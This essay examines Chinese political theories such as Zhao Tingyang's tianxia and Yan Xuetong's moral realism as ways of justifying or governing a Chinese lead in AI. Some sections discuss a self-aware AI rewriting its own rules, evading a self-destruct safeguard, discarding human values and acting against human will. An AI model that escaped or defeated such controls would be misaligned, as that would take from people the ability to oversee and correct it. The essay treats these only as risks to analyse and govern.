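Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, has tried to reclaim tianxia from the nationalists. In a 2015 essay he proposes a "new tianxia" with no centre and no ranking of peoples. MCLC's *Xu Jilin, 'The New Tianxia'* explains that he reads the old division between Chinese and barbarians as one of civilisation, not race. Outsiders could join if they recognised the civilisation's brilliance. That was generous by the standards of the time, but newcomers still had to look up to others, which is why Xu wants a new version.

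Xu argues against Chinese writers such as Zhang Weiwei, who hold that China is unique and should ignore the West. Xu replies that China was great when it was open, and that a civilisation must by definition have something to offer everyone. Hopwood-Phillips quotes him as saying in 2012 that if rediscovering tianxia meant opposing the mainstream of world civilisation, China would be better off without it. Zhao, by contrast, thinks the ideas of the European Enlightenment are exhausted.

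Removing the centre answers Callahan and Dreyer but leaves it unclear who would hold the system together. Debray says, "There can be no unity without a unifying, dominating force." He exaggerates, since the European Union has lasted for decades without a single dominant member. But the EU has treaties, courts and a budget, and its members chose to join. Supporters of tianxia have designed nothing comparable for the whole world. Without a strong centre, which would bring back the hierarchy, the strongest state can ignore the rules whenever it likes.

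### Has Beijing adopted it?

Zhao doesn't claim that China already practises tianxia. When Hanafi asked him to assess the country today, he said he was "not sure if China could be considered a Tianxia paradigm", because tianxia is a concept for the whole world and its time has not yet come. He saw China as a partial example, though, a state with a "world pattern" inside it, and praised the Han dynasty for governing different peoples under different systems. He hesitated even to call modern China a Confucian society.

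Hopwood-Phillips nevertheless says that Xi gave tianxia his "seal of approval" as a guiding theory in the mid-2010s. His evidence is mostly that officials use old phrases such as "all under heaven as one family" and "harmonising myriad nations", and that state television used the first in a 2022 programme about Xi's view of the world. MCLC's *China's Tianxia* also notes that Xi has mentioned tianxia in speeches.

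This is weak evidence, because tianxia is an ordinary word and Chinese politicians quote the classics much as Western ones quote the Bible. Ge's concern that the tianxia system was affecting real politics is more serious. He still treated the system as a scholars' fantasy in 2015, but he had changed his mind by 2017, after watching Xi visit the birthplace of Confucius and address an international Confucian association while Confucian scholars grew excited about their prospects. These events show that the party wanted the prestige of Confucian tradition, but not that it had accepted Zhao's theory.

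Official doctrine, however, differs from Zhao's tianxia in content. Beijing builds on the UN and sovereign equality, whereas Zhao wants an authority that could overrule states, and says the UN cannot be one because it has no power above them. The leadership's main phrase was also first used about Taiwan, not tianxia. Callahan, in *China's grand strategy in a post-western world*, likewise distinguished Hu Jintao's official "harmonious world" from the unofficial visions that competed with it.

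Chinese leaders have good reason to borrow Zhao's language without adopting his world constitution. The constitution would let foreigners overrule Beijing on any question that affected all humanity, and Zhao lists AI among these questions. This is conjecture, but a China with a decisive strategic advantage might be less wary of a world authority, because it would probably control it.

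## Why does Zhao Tingyang think superintelligence needs a world authority?

Zhao wants an authority above states to keep peace between civilisations, but also because he fears that people will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and lose control of it.

This makes him unusual among Chinese philosophers. Song writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many of them worry AI will weaken human autonomy, but that there is much less panic in China than in the West about AI ending humanity. Many doubt that machines will ever surpass human intelligence. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism also never placed humans at the top of the universe, and Daoism already has many immortals, so it could count a digital being among them.

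In 2018, Jeffrey Ding introduced English readers to an essay in which Zhao set out his fears about AI. According to Ding's summary, *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao's near-term worries are the choices self-driving cars must make, unemployment, people growing apart, and AI weapons. His long-term worry is superintelligence, for which he wants a political solution, a tianxia system. Zhao returned to the subject in a 2022 book, which Zhou reviews in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Routledge lists the English edition as *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao, 2027), with most of the chapters in a part called "Before ChatGPT".

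Zhao's argument has four premises:

1. A self-aware AI that could rewrite its own rules would threaten human existence.
2. No technical safeguard is certain to control such an AI, so the only sure protection is not to build it.
3. States and companies have reasons to build it anyway.
4. Only an authority above states can stop them.

He concludes that the world needs such an authority. As Zhou reports, he thinks only a tianxia system could manage the world's technological risks.

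### Does the danger depend on self-consciousness?

Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger of AI comes from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. Every machine is better than people at something, and a program that beats any human at Go is not a threat to anyone. In his view, a machine without self-awareness stays within the rules its makers gave it, however powerful it becomes.

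Zhao compares such a machine to a system of mathematics, which can produce endless theorems but contained no statements about itself until the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to construct them. People can reflect on their own rules because they can use language to describe and revise language itself. Zhao argues that if an AI invented an equally flexible language of its own, it could reinterpret and rebuild any program, including the ones meant to restrain it.

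Zhao, then, largely uses "self-consciousness" to mean an ability, which an AI might have without feeling anything. This makes his first premise easier to defend, but the premise is still too narrow. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, sees the greatest threat in what he calls autonomous logic, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). In his account, even an AI that shared human values and never questioned its rules could wreck civilisation by carrying out human goals without limit.

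Some of Zhao's examples are also outdated. He wrote that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever, while a person would have the sense to stop. Today's chatbots answer that pi has no last digit. He did expect AI to solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, one day. He called this computation rather than thought, but either way, a system capable of it could also do a great deal of harm.

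The premise works better if it is about AI that could cause a catastrophe nobody could stop, whether or not the AI is self-aware. A rule based on this premise would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can test whether a system can break into a power grid, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. It would also give a world authority much more to control, since many useful systems have dangerous abilities.

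### Why wouldn't an off switch be enough?

Zhao proposes technical safeguards. One is abundant energy, from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that people and machines would not have to compete for it. Another is a self-destruct program that would go off if the AI tried to alter its code or remove the program. He calls this a "Gödelian" detonator and admits that it is a philosopher's fancy and that scientists may not be able to build it.

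A detonator built to destroy a dangerous AI could fail in two ways. A self-aware AI might find a way round it that its designers had not foreseen. Or the detonator might work, but only after people had come to rely on the AI for survival, so destroying the machine would also cut off their food, power and medicine. Zhao concludes that the only certain protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself, because people can control AI only if it remains flawed.

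Zhao has even less faith in teaching AI good values. People disagree about values, so an AI that learned one group's might despise everyone else. A superintelligence would also have no reason to keep a moral code that served only humans, and might delete it like a virus. He would prefer a machine with no desires or values. This puts him at odds with Xi, who said in July 2026 that "humanity's common values" should shape AI's values.

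The weak point in this premise is the demand for certainty. Governments build nuclear power stations when they judge the risk small enough, even though no safeguard on them is certain to work either. Zhao replies that some risks are different, because nobody can learn from a mistake that ends the human species. He draws on *shengsheng*, an idea about the continuation of life from the ancient *Book of Changes*, to argue that no technology able to destroy humanity should be developed. This is a strong reason for caution, but it leaves open how small a risk would be acceptable, and a rule that allowed no risk would forbid much more than superintelligence.

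### Would states really race?

Zhao's third premise rests on the familiar problem that choices rational for each party can lead to disaster for everyone. He adds that ethical objections have little influence once money, technology and political power combine.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would get more if they both held back than if they both raced.

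These invented numbers leave out Zhao's first premise, that superintelligence might destroy the people who build it. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, with 0 points for everyone. A state that races alone can then expect 4 × (1 − *p*):

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
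| 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Once the risk is above 25%, a state does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. This is the same problem as Rousseau's stag hunt, which Luise Müller raised with Zhao in Zhao, Feger and colleagues' *Berlin debates*. Hunters need one another to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone and will do so if he doubts the others will help.

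So the more governments believed Zhao's warning, the less reason they would have to race. His first premise, if widely accepted, weakens his third.

Governments may not accept a world authority, though, and an essay from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, suggests why. Its author describes repeated conferences where experts agree on shared risks, sign declarations and then return to fierce competition. He suspects that defining AI risk has become a contest between states. If he is right, a Chinese official who hears an American warning about superintelligence may wonder whether it is meant to slow China down, and an American official may wonder whether Zhao wants to slow the United States down.

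### Could treaties do the same work?

If states would hold back as long as they trusted their rivals to do the same, a treaty with good inspections might be enough, without a world government. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is an encouraging example, because only nine states have such weapons today, far fewer than many governments once feared. But it did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

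Zhao could reply that the world survived North Korea's bomb but might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence. If a single breach could be fatal, a treaty that works almost everywhere is not good enough. This is the best argument for his fourth premise, but a world authority could miss a hidden data centre just as easily as treaty inspectors could. Its main advantage would be the power to use force against a government that refused to let inspectors in, though this would work against the strongest state only if the authority were stronger.

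One less ambitious proposal is a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. In Peng (2026), *Superintelligence development*, an interview China Daily published in February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses an open letter calling for such a ban and explains why safety should come first. Governments could impose the ban through their own laws and check on one another by treaty. It would probably not hold forever, but it might give researchers time to find better safeguards.

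Zhao now sounds less sure of the remedy. In a June 2026 recommendation of Yang's book, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he wrote, without making an exception for tianxia, that all strategies for responding to superintelligence have shortcomings and "may prove ineffective".

### What if one state already leads?

Zhao's world authority would include two expert committees with a veto, replacing the two divinations in the ancient statesman Jizi's voting system. Under Jizi's rules, if only one divination was unfavourable, the king could still go ahead with a plan at home, where he could control the results, but not with a risky venture abroad. Applied to AI, this rule would let either committee alone block a superintelligence, since no country could be sure of keeping the effects within its borders.

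All this assumes that the authority already exists. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage first, nobody could set up an authority over it without its consent.

An AI-dominant China might then offer to do the job itself. It could say that superintelligence endangers everyone, that other countries are racing towards it, that no existing institution can stop them, and that China can. This argument keeps Zhao's first three premises but replaces his authority above all states with one state above the others.

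Suppose Beijing announced that a laboratory near Paris was about to produce a self-aware AI and demanded that France close it. France could not prove Beijing wrong, because there is no agreed test for self-awareness. If the French refused, China could cut off the laboratory's supplies or sabotage its computers, and say that it was protecting humanity. China might be right about the danger. This scenario is conjecture, and the United States could use the same argument if it led in AI.

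Zhao's own conditions would forbid China from acting this way alone. He wants to prohibit self-reflective superintelligence altogether, so China would have to stop its own laboratories too. In a world with "no outside", France would be a full member of the system and would help make the rules. Under his rewritten golden rule, French objections would count, and Confucian improvement would require France to gain from the arrangement. The last condition is the easiest to get around, because Beijing could say that France had gained safety.

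Zhao's fears about inequality also support a world authority. He has written that the first people to enhance themselves with AI and gene editing might use their power to stop anyone else from catching up, creating a new kind of slavery. If China banned superintelligence abroad while developing its own, it would likewise be using its power to stop other countries from catching up.

Other governments could use Zhao's conditions to judge a Chinese offer of a world authority. The offer would be close to what he has in mind if the authority's inspectors could close a laboratory in Hangzhou as well as one near Paris, and China couldn't dismiss them. If they could inspect only foreign laboratories, Beijing would be using his warning without accepting his conditions. But China could still ignore the conditions, since Zhao has no way to enforce them against the strongest state.

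An emergency would be harder to judge. If a foreign laboratory really were weeks away from causing a disaster and no world authority existed, most people would probably want someone to stop it. Zhao's conditions would require everyone's participation when there was no time to arrange it. An emergency is also when a dominant state could most easily justify acting alone.

### Is Zhao China's Bostrom?

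In the title of his 2018 translation issue, Ding asked whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written widely on superintelligence, directed the Oxford institute where Ding worked at the time. He uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. That body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, as long as nobody could successfully challenge it.

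Zhao and Bostrom agree on a good deal, including that ordinary politics can't cope with the most dangerous inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2018) suggests that scientific progress may eventually produce a technology that devastates civilisation by default. He argues that stabilising such a world would take much stronger global governance and preventive policing to stop people before they can use the technology.

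But Bostrom's worry about AI doesn't depend on self-consciousness. In his best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He also takes seriously the problem of giving AI the right values, while Zhao would rather AI had no values.

Bostrom is also more direct about policing. Zhao would leave domestic affairs to states, but an authority that banned superintelligence would have to interfere in them by inspecting data centres and perhaps watching the people who work there. Zhao can say that a danger to the whole world is no longer a domestic matter, but this would open a large part of every country's technology industry to outside control.

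It is hard to say whether tianxia would be a singleton, but it would probably have to be one at least for dangerous technology, even if states went on running their own schools and courts. Zhao describes a network without a hegemonic centre, which sounds like the opposite. But to do the job he gives it, the network would have to be able to overrule any state on AI, and that would make it the highest decision-maker on that subject.

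A China with a decisive strategic advantage could also be a singleton, because Bostrom's term describes where power lies, regardless of whether anyone agreed to put it there. Zhao's theory distinguishes such a China from a world authority that belongs to everyone. He would accept only the second, though he is much less clear about how to create it.

### Could AI help to run the authority?

Zhao also hopes that AI will make collective decisions wiser. In the 2023 interview with Hanafi, he suggested that "super AI" might one day supplement human minds, or join with them to form a shared subject that was "smarter and less ideological". He thinks it could support his "smart democracy". In Berlin, he listed AI among the technologies that a tianxia system would need.

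This is an odd hope for someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence. He may mean a very capable system without self-awareness, which by his own account would be safe, but a mind that shared in human thinking sounds like more than a tool. The word "bi-subjectivities" in the English title of his book suggests that he has become more interested in how two kinds of mind might live together, though a title is weak evidence that his views have changed.

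If the authority relied on AI, it would matter who built it. Suppose the scientific committee used a Chinese model to assess the safety of a proposed French system. The model's developers might have trained it, deliberately or not, to rate foreign systems more harshly than Chinese ones, and the committee might not notice. Members could reduce this risk by using open-weight models, which their own experts could examine, or by comparing the answers of models from several countries. That would be much harder if China had the most capable systems and nobody else's were good enough to check them.

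## Could a Chinese AI lead be justified as leadership and not hegemony?

Zhao Tingyang wants an authority above all states, but Yan Xuetong, a realist international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, assumes that states will keep competing for power with nobody above them to enforce rules. In his theory, moral realism, a state needs strength to lead, but whether others follow depends on how well it leads. The theory offers a more direct defence of a Chinese lead in AI than tianxia does, because Yan accepts that one state may stand above the rest if it behaves well.

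### From strength to authority

In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, Yan (2019) tries to explain how a rising state can overtake a dominant one that starts with more resources. He separates three things that English speakers often call "power". Capability is a state's strength, such as its army and economy. Power, in his narrower sense, is influence backed by force, as when drivers obey a police officer because they have to. Authority is influence that comes from trust, as when patients follow a doctor's advice because they trust her knowledge.

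He expresses a state's overall capability as a formula:

comprehensive capability = (military + economy + culture) × political capability

Political capability depends mainly on how well a government chooses and carries out reforms, and a good reputation abroad adds to it. Suppose the dominant state has resources worth 30 and political capability of 0.5, while a rising state has 20 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives the rising state 18 and the dominant state 15, so the rising state is stronger with a third fewer resources. A lead in AI would add to a country's military and economic strength, but bad enough leaders could waste nearly all of it.

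I had to invent these numbers, which is the formula's weakness. Analysts can count warships, but they have no agreed measure of political capability, so they can always explain a state's success afterwards by saying it was well led.

The distinction between power and authority is more useful. In Yan's view, American power kept growing until the 2008 financial crisis, but American authority fell sharply after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN authorisation. China could likewise have the most capable AI systems and still find few countries willing to follow it.

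### Four kinds of leading state

Yan takes his idea of good leadership from Xunzi, a philosopher of the late Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when rival Chinese kingdoms fought for supremacy. Xunzi distinguished three kinds of ruler by what they tried to win. A true king won people over through justice, a hegemon won allies by being trustworthy, and the third kind seized land through force and intrigue. In *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, Kallio (2026) writes that Yan translated the three as humane authority, hegemony and tyranny in a 2011 book.

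In 2019 Yan added a fourth type, "anemocracy", and sorted all four by whether a leading state is trustworthy and whether it acts on consistent principles:

| Type | Trustworthy? | Consistent? | Yan's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humane authority | Yes | Yes | The Western Zhou dynasty; the United States under Franklin Roosevelt |
| Hegemony | Yes, to its allies | No, it has a double standard | The state of Qi in 651 BCE; both superpowers in the Cold War |
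| Tyranny | No | Yes, it always relies on force | The Qin dynasty; Nazi Germany; wartime Japan |
| Anemocracy | No | No, it bullies the weak and gives way to the strong | King You of Zhou |

King You lit the warning beacons when there was no invasion, to amuse his favourite concubine, and his allies rushed to defend him. When invaders later came, the allies stayed at home.

"Hegemony" therefore has a third meaning, besides the Western one and that of *baquan*. Yan's hegemon is reliable towards its allies and ruthless towards its rivals, and he ranks this kind of power second of the four. Chinese officials who promise never to seek hegemony are ruling out something that he considers much better than tyranny.

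Yan wrote in 2019 that China was unlikely to become a humane authority in the foreseeable future, partly because its government pursued different values at home and abroad. Traditionally, a humane authority must govern its own people by the values it follows in foreign affairs. He placed his hopes in Chinese millennials, who had studied foreign languages and cultures as children. By 2022, Kallio reports, he was publicly criticising the generation after them for a baseless sense of superiority over other countries.

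### What would a humane authority do with an AI lead?

Yan gives a humane authority three duties: to follow international norms itself, to reward states that follow them, and to punish states that break them. So cutting off another country's AI would not by itself disqualify China as a humane authority. If China cut off a government that was using AI to bomb its own villages, and would do the same to a close partner, it would be enforcing a rule. If it cut off Lithuania for letting Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwan", it would only be punishing a country that had displeased it.

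He also expects major powers to obey the rules more strictly than anyone else. Kallio reports that he has suggested that, as long as nuclear weapons do not spread, the states that have them should reduce their arsenals and give security guarantees to the states that don't. By analogy, an AI-dominant China could ask other countries not to build the most dangerous systems, but in return it would have to limit its own systems, promise not to use AI against those countries, and let them check that it was complying.

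Applied to AI, the four types would look roughly like this:

| What China does with its lead | Type |
|---|---|
| It accepts the limits and inspections it demands of others, and keeps supplying countries it is quarrelling with | Humane authority |
| It supplies and protects its partners reliably, but exempts them from rules it enforces on rivals | Hegemony |
| It cuts off anyone, partners included, whenever it would gain by doing so | Tyranny |
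| It breaks promises to countries that cannot retaliate and gives way to those that can | Anemocracy |

China's double standards would count against its claim to leadership. It opposes sanctions but restricted mineral exports to Japan, and it champions sovereignty but would not call Russia the invader of Ukraine. If an AI-dominant China kept applying double standards while keeping its word to its partners, it would be a hegemon in Yan's sense.

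Good behaviour abroad would not be enough either. If police in Chengdu used AI to find and silence critics while diplomats in Geneva promised "people-centred" AI, China would have different values at home and abroad. But Xunzi's standard does not require democracy. He thought rulers existed to benefit the people, and Kallio points out that Xunzi could imagine only a monarch doing this.

Yan proposes a rough test of whether an action is moral, based on a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it fits universally accepted codes. The action passes if the answer is "yes" more often than "no". This at least gives outsiders something to check. But if every answer has equal weight, an action that does grave wrong can pass by meeting several minor standards. An AI-dominant China might switch off a country's hospitals and still pass because it gave proper notice, paid compensation and sent a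 polite ambassador.

### Would Washington and Beijing write the rules?

Yan expects China and the United States to be the only two AI superpowers. In a book on the decade to 2035, he forecasts intense competition between them but little risk of direct war. Yan (2026) summarised the argument in January in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, qualifying nearly every prediction with "may". He scored his own earlier forecasts, for the years to 2023, as 82.3% accurate.

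His argument for 2035 goes roughly as follows:

1. The military gap between the two countries narrows, which intensifies their arms race but makes both more careful to avoid war.
2. Their main contest moves to cyberspace, digital technology and AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.
3. AGI might act against human will, with consequences as severe as a nuclear winter, so both countries want rules for it.
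4. They negotiate these rules mainly with each other, then offer them to everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear non-proliferation.

Beijing officially rejects a "G2", a world led jointly by China and the United States, as Yan and Sun Xuefeng write in their essay for RSIS. Yan told an audience in Delhi in March that a G2 is impossible because the two countries are competing too hard, above all over AI and cyberspace, according to ThePrint's *There can never be a 'G2' with US & China* (2026).

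Yan does not contradict himself by expecting joint rules without joint leadership. Washington and Moscow agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though each had thousands aimed at the other.

The difference might not impress Brazil or Indonesia, though. China has promised that all countries will write international rules together, but if the two superpowers presented a finished text on AGI, other countries would have had little part in writing it. The nuclear precedent is not reassuring, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five states as nuclear powers, India has never signed it, and China itself stayed out until 1992. Yan does leave a supplementary role for multilateral talks. Beijing could keep its promise by bringing a draft to the UN or WAICO, provided that other members could really change it.

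Yan's forecast also depends on the two sides being fairly equal. He argues that competitors of similar strength tend to respond in kind, but a much stronger side tends to seek a quick victory. By that reasoning, a China with a *decisive strategic advantage* would be tempted to press its lead instead of negotiating. If joint rules are possible at all, the best time to agree on them is probably before either country is far ahead.

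In his forecast, Yan discusses who might govern the United States after Trump but not who might govern China in 2035, which is odd given how much weight he puts on leaders. He warned in 2019 that leaders who stay in power for a long time often become more impulsive and less aware of risk, and gave Vladimir Putin as an example of one who grew more aggressive. If Xi is still in charge in 2035, he will have led the party for 23 years.

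### Customers are not allies

China's refusal to form alliances is a serious problem for Yan's theory of how states win followers. He thinks a leading state earns trust mainly by protecting other countries, and that the number of its allies is a key sign of its credibility. In 2019 he wrote that non-alignment undermines China's credibility. Carnegie China's note on Yan (2016), in *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, records that he had already been calling for more military partnerships abroad and a more humane society at home.

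Yan doesn't expect Beijing to take this advice. In his forecast for 2035, China may match the United States in political and economic influence, and other governments may trust American promises less than Chinese ones. But China may stay non-aligned, and without allies its influence in international security may still be weaker than America's.

Part of China's advantage in trust comes from American unreliability. Yan expects other countries to see that Chinese foreign policy changes less than American policy from one leader to the next. That consistency matters to a government choosing a technology supplier for the next twenty years. However, a country can also be consistent in treating others badly.

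Yan's predictions for Japan and Brazil show how security could shape the market for AI. He expects Japan to choose American digital standards because it relies on American military protection, and therefore to trade more digital goods and services with the United States. Brazil has no such protector, and he thinks its greatest cybersecurity threat will probably come from the United States, so it is likely to choose Chinese standards. China might therefore struggle to achieve the *widest adoption* among America's allies, even with cheaper or better AI.

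A country that bought Chinese AI would not necessarily support China in a crisis, either. Yan made a similar point about trade in a February conversation, saying that China's economic ties do not automatically become political alliances (SYNAPSE, *China has no intention to replace US as a global leader*, 2026). Malaysia, for example, might use a Chinese model in its tax office and still want the US Navy in the region.

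AI could also make China's customers harder to distinguish from allies, though this is conjecture. If only Chinese systems could stop the most dangerous cyberattacks, countries would depend on China for their defence without signing a treaty, and Beijing could still say it had no allies. By Yan's standards, China would have to protect these countries reliably, even when doing so was expensive or risked conflict with the United States.

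Beijing can't easily adopt the rest of Yan's theory either. He thinks order requires a hierarchy in which the leading state rewards and punishes others, and this conflicts with China's official doctrine of sovereign equality. Chinese leaders could call an AI lead "moral leadership", but to justify it in Yan's terms they would have to admit that China was leading other states.

### Is it morality if it pays?

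Moral realism has attracted plenty of criticism, which Yan has encouraged. *The Essence of Interstate Leadership* (Yan and Fang, 2023) is a book-length debate about the theory. One common complaint is that morality in the theory is only a means to power.

Yan agrees that his approach to morality is instrumental. In his view, a state's material strength determines its interests, and morality affects only how its leaders pursue them. A humane authority and a tyranny of equal strength would therefore have much the same interests.

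He has a reasonable defence. He judges governments by what they do, whatever their motives, and other countries can observe actions much more easily than sincerity. He also holds that a government's main moral duty is to its own people, so a president who ruined his country to help foreigners would not be a good one. Countries that benefit from Chinese AI may not care whether Beijing supplies it out of kindness or ambition.

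If a decisive strategic advantage let China do without willing followers, it might no longer benefit from behaving well, and its lead would be harder to justify as leadership. Yan would answer that authority lasts longer than force. The order that the Qin dynasty imposed by conquest lasted only fourteen years.

AI might weaken this answer. Qin's rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could desert or rebel, while a future government might need far fewer people to control everyone else. This too is conjecture, but it makes the Qin example least reassuring for the strongest form of AI dominance.

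Yan's standard also requires moral codes that all states accept. He argues that such codes exist, because people in every culture value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Chinese leaders would have to stop denying that universal values exist before they could claim humane authority by his standard.

Even with agreed codes, Yan's judgements can be generous. He chose Roosevelt's administration as his modern model of humane authority because it liberated occupied countries and helped to create the UN. But the administration also sent about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to internment camps, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a humane authority must follow the same values at home and abroad. If Roosevelt's administration still qualifies as a humane authority, an AI-dominant China could ask for similar leniency.

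### What did Xunzi get right?

Other critics, including the political scientist Victoria Hui, object to how Yan uses ancient texts. In *Debating the Chinese School(s) of IR Theory*, Lu, Ren and colleagues note that Hui, who titled her review of Yan's 2011 book "Building Castles in the Sand", objects to extrapolating from selected philosophical traditions to foreign policy or general theories.

Xunzi connected a state's standing abroad with how its ruler governed at home, but Kallio argues that Yan does not address where a state's morality comes from. This is a little harsh, since Yan does require the same values at home and abroad, but he doesn't explain how a one-party government would acquire those values or what would make it keep them.

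Yan draws on modern cases and on other ancient thinkers besides Xunzi, and he admits that the modern world is very different from ancient China. He presents his four types as simplified models, since most real states are mixtures. He wants others to judge his theory by its predictions. In 2019 he forecast that China and the United States would not fight a direct war before the end of 2028 and that China would keep refusing alliances. Both forecasts have held so far, but neither shows that moral leadership wins followers, because nuclear weapons and Chinese caution could explain both outcomes just as well.

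Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, accepts that leaders matter but doubts that the world can count on good ones. In *We Will Need to Be Lucky* (2026), he objects that Yan says little about how such leaders come to power or the circumstances they face. Countries choose their leaders in so many ways, from elections to party intrigue, that he considers the leaders' moral quality almost random. In *Yan Xuetong says policy makers should be placed at the center* (2025), Yan had already defended his focus on leaders by arguing that theories based on the structure of the international system have failed to explain recent events.

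Buzan also expects wealth and power to spread so widely that no state will have the capability or the legitimacy to dominate all the others. If he is right, the most extreme form of AI dominance will never arise. But a decisive strategic advantage would reverse this trend, and much would then depend on who led the state that had it.

Xunzi's own experience is a reason not to assume that morality will win. According to Kallio, Qin's chief minister boasted to Xunzi that Qin had succeeded by doing whatever suited the circumstances. Xunzi replied that this was short-sighted and left Qin in constant danger of the other states uniting against it. But within a few decades, Qin had conquered them all. Later emperors praised Confucian virtue but kept many of Qin's harsh laws and punishments. Kallio sees a risk that China will do something similar, outwardly adopting humane authority while relying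 on the tools of hegemony.

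## How would Chinese strategists turn an AI lead into an order?

Yan Xuetong's theory is about how a leading state should treat the countries that follow it. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, focuses on getting countries to follow China. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he urges the government to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI to as many countries as possible. He lists driverless cars, household robots, and teaching, surgical and even military systems. He says China should grab markets the way people once grabbed land, "even at a loss if necessary".

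Di often exchanges views with officials at the foreign ministry and the state planning agency, but he writes as a professor and does not speak for them.

### Encircling the cities

Di thinks Americans pursue AI the way Daoists pursued immortality, expecting a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and then outperform every human expert. He writes that Chinese companies use AI in mines, ports, hospitals and hotels, and depend on revenue from their customers. One robotics firm he visited has a café where two mechanical arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

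Some Chinese companies do build general models, and Di likes that they publish them. He thinks American firms will struggle to keep a monopoly on something their rivals give away. He compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up their strength in rural areas before they challenged the cities. In Di's comparison, developing countries are the countryside.

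Mao's armies eventually took the cities, so the comparison is awkward for a government that promises win-win cooperation. The diplomatic pressure Di recommends would also be hard to reconcile with China's promise that big countries do not impose their will on small ones.

He expects data and cash flow to decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States. If they use Chinese AI, their data will improve it, their payments will fund it, and the better product will attract more users. Chinese factories made industrial goods cheap worldwide over thirty years, and he wants Chinese developers to do the same with AI over the next thirty.

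Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes much the same policy more gently in *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, 2026). Xiao says China treats AI as a global public good and wants more countries to share in it, while others treat it as a strategic asset. Xiao wrote in English for foreigners, and Di wrote in Chinese for his university's monthly report. That is some reason to trust Di more about motives, though professors also exaggerate to get officials' attention.

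### What if the singularity comes?

Di doubts that AI will ever reach the singularity, the point at which it would improve itself so fast that it left human experts behind, though he suspects it will keep getting closer. He also suspects that superintelligence is mostly a comforting dream for an American industry under pressure from Chinese rivals. He expects the AI bubble to burst by 2030.

His plan depends on this bet because if an American company built a superintelligence first, the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it would hardly matter whose model ran the hospitals in Jakarta.

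Progress in 2026 has made the bet look worse, and AI's abilities have shown no sign of levelling off. In 2025 Di could still write that some firms found AI slower at coding than human programmers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. An AI that programs at an expert level can help build its successor, which is how a singularity would probably start, though Mythos does not amount to one.

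Others in China already disagreed with him. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Jamestown argues that Beijing is combining general AI with wide adoption rather than treating them as alternatives. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that the head of the Chinese lab Z.ai wants models to learn continuously from the results of their own actions. In January 2025, the army's newspaper gave a full page to AGI and warfare, according to *PLA Daily Translation* (2026).

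Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, agrees with Di that China should stop copying the American approach to the AI race. But he still wants to pursue AGI, starting from values and Chinese philosophy instead of ever more data. His view appears in Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026), a digest of Chinese policy debate.

### Does power lie in the market or at the frontier?

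Analysts at CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, have given two different answers. The answer from its president, Fu Xiaoqiang, is close to Di's. Cao's *In the new world order, market power trumps military might* quotes Fu's view that "market appeal, technological innovation and institutional influence" are becoming the main measures of competition. By these measures, China could gain more power from a very good model that a hundred governments use than from a slightly better one that it keeps to itself.

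Li Yan, who runs the president's office at CICIR, is more worried about frontier models. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (June 2026), Li argues that models like Claude Mythos can penetrate finance, energy and defence systems, and so give their owners a near-monopoly on "digital sovereignty". Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected users, including the American and British governments, because it feared misuse. Li calls this an "exclusive AI club" that most countries cannot join, and concludes that China needs independent technology.

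The club became less exclusive five days after Li's article appeared, when Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. But the complaint would apply to China too. If a laboratory in Hangzhou built the world's best hacking system, China would have to share it, which would be dangerous, or restrict it and create its own club. Li presents China as a defender of global AI security and an opponent of monopolies, but does not explain which it would choose.

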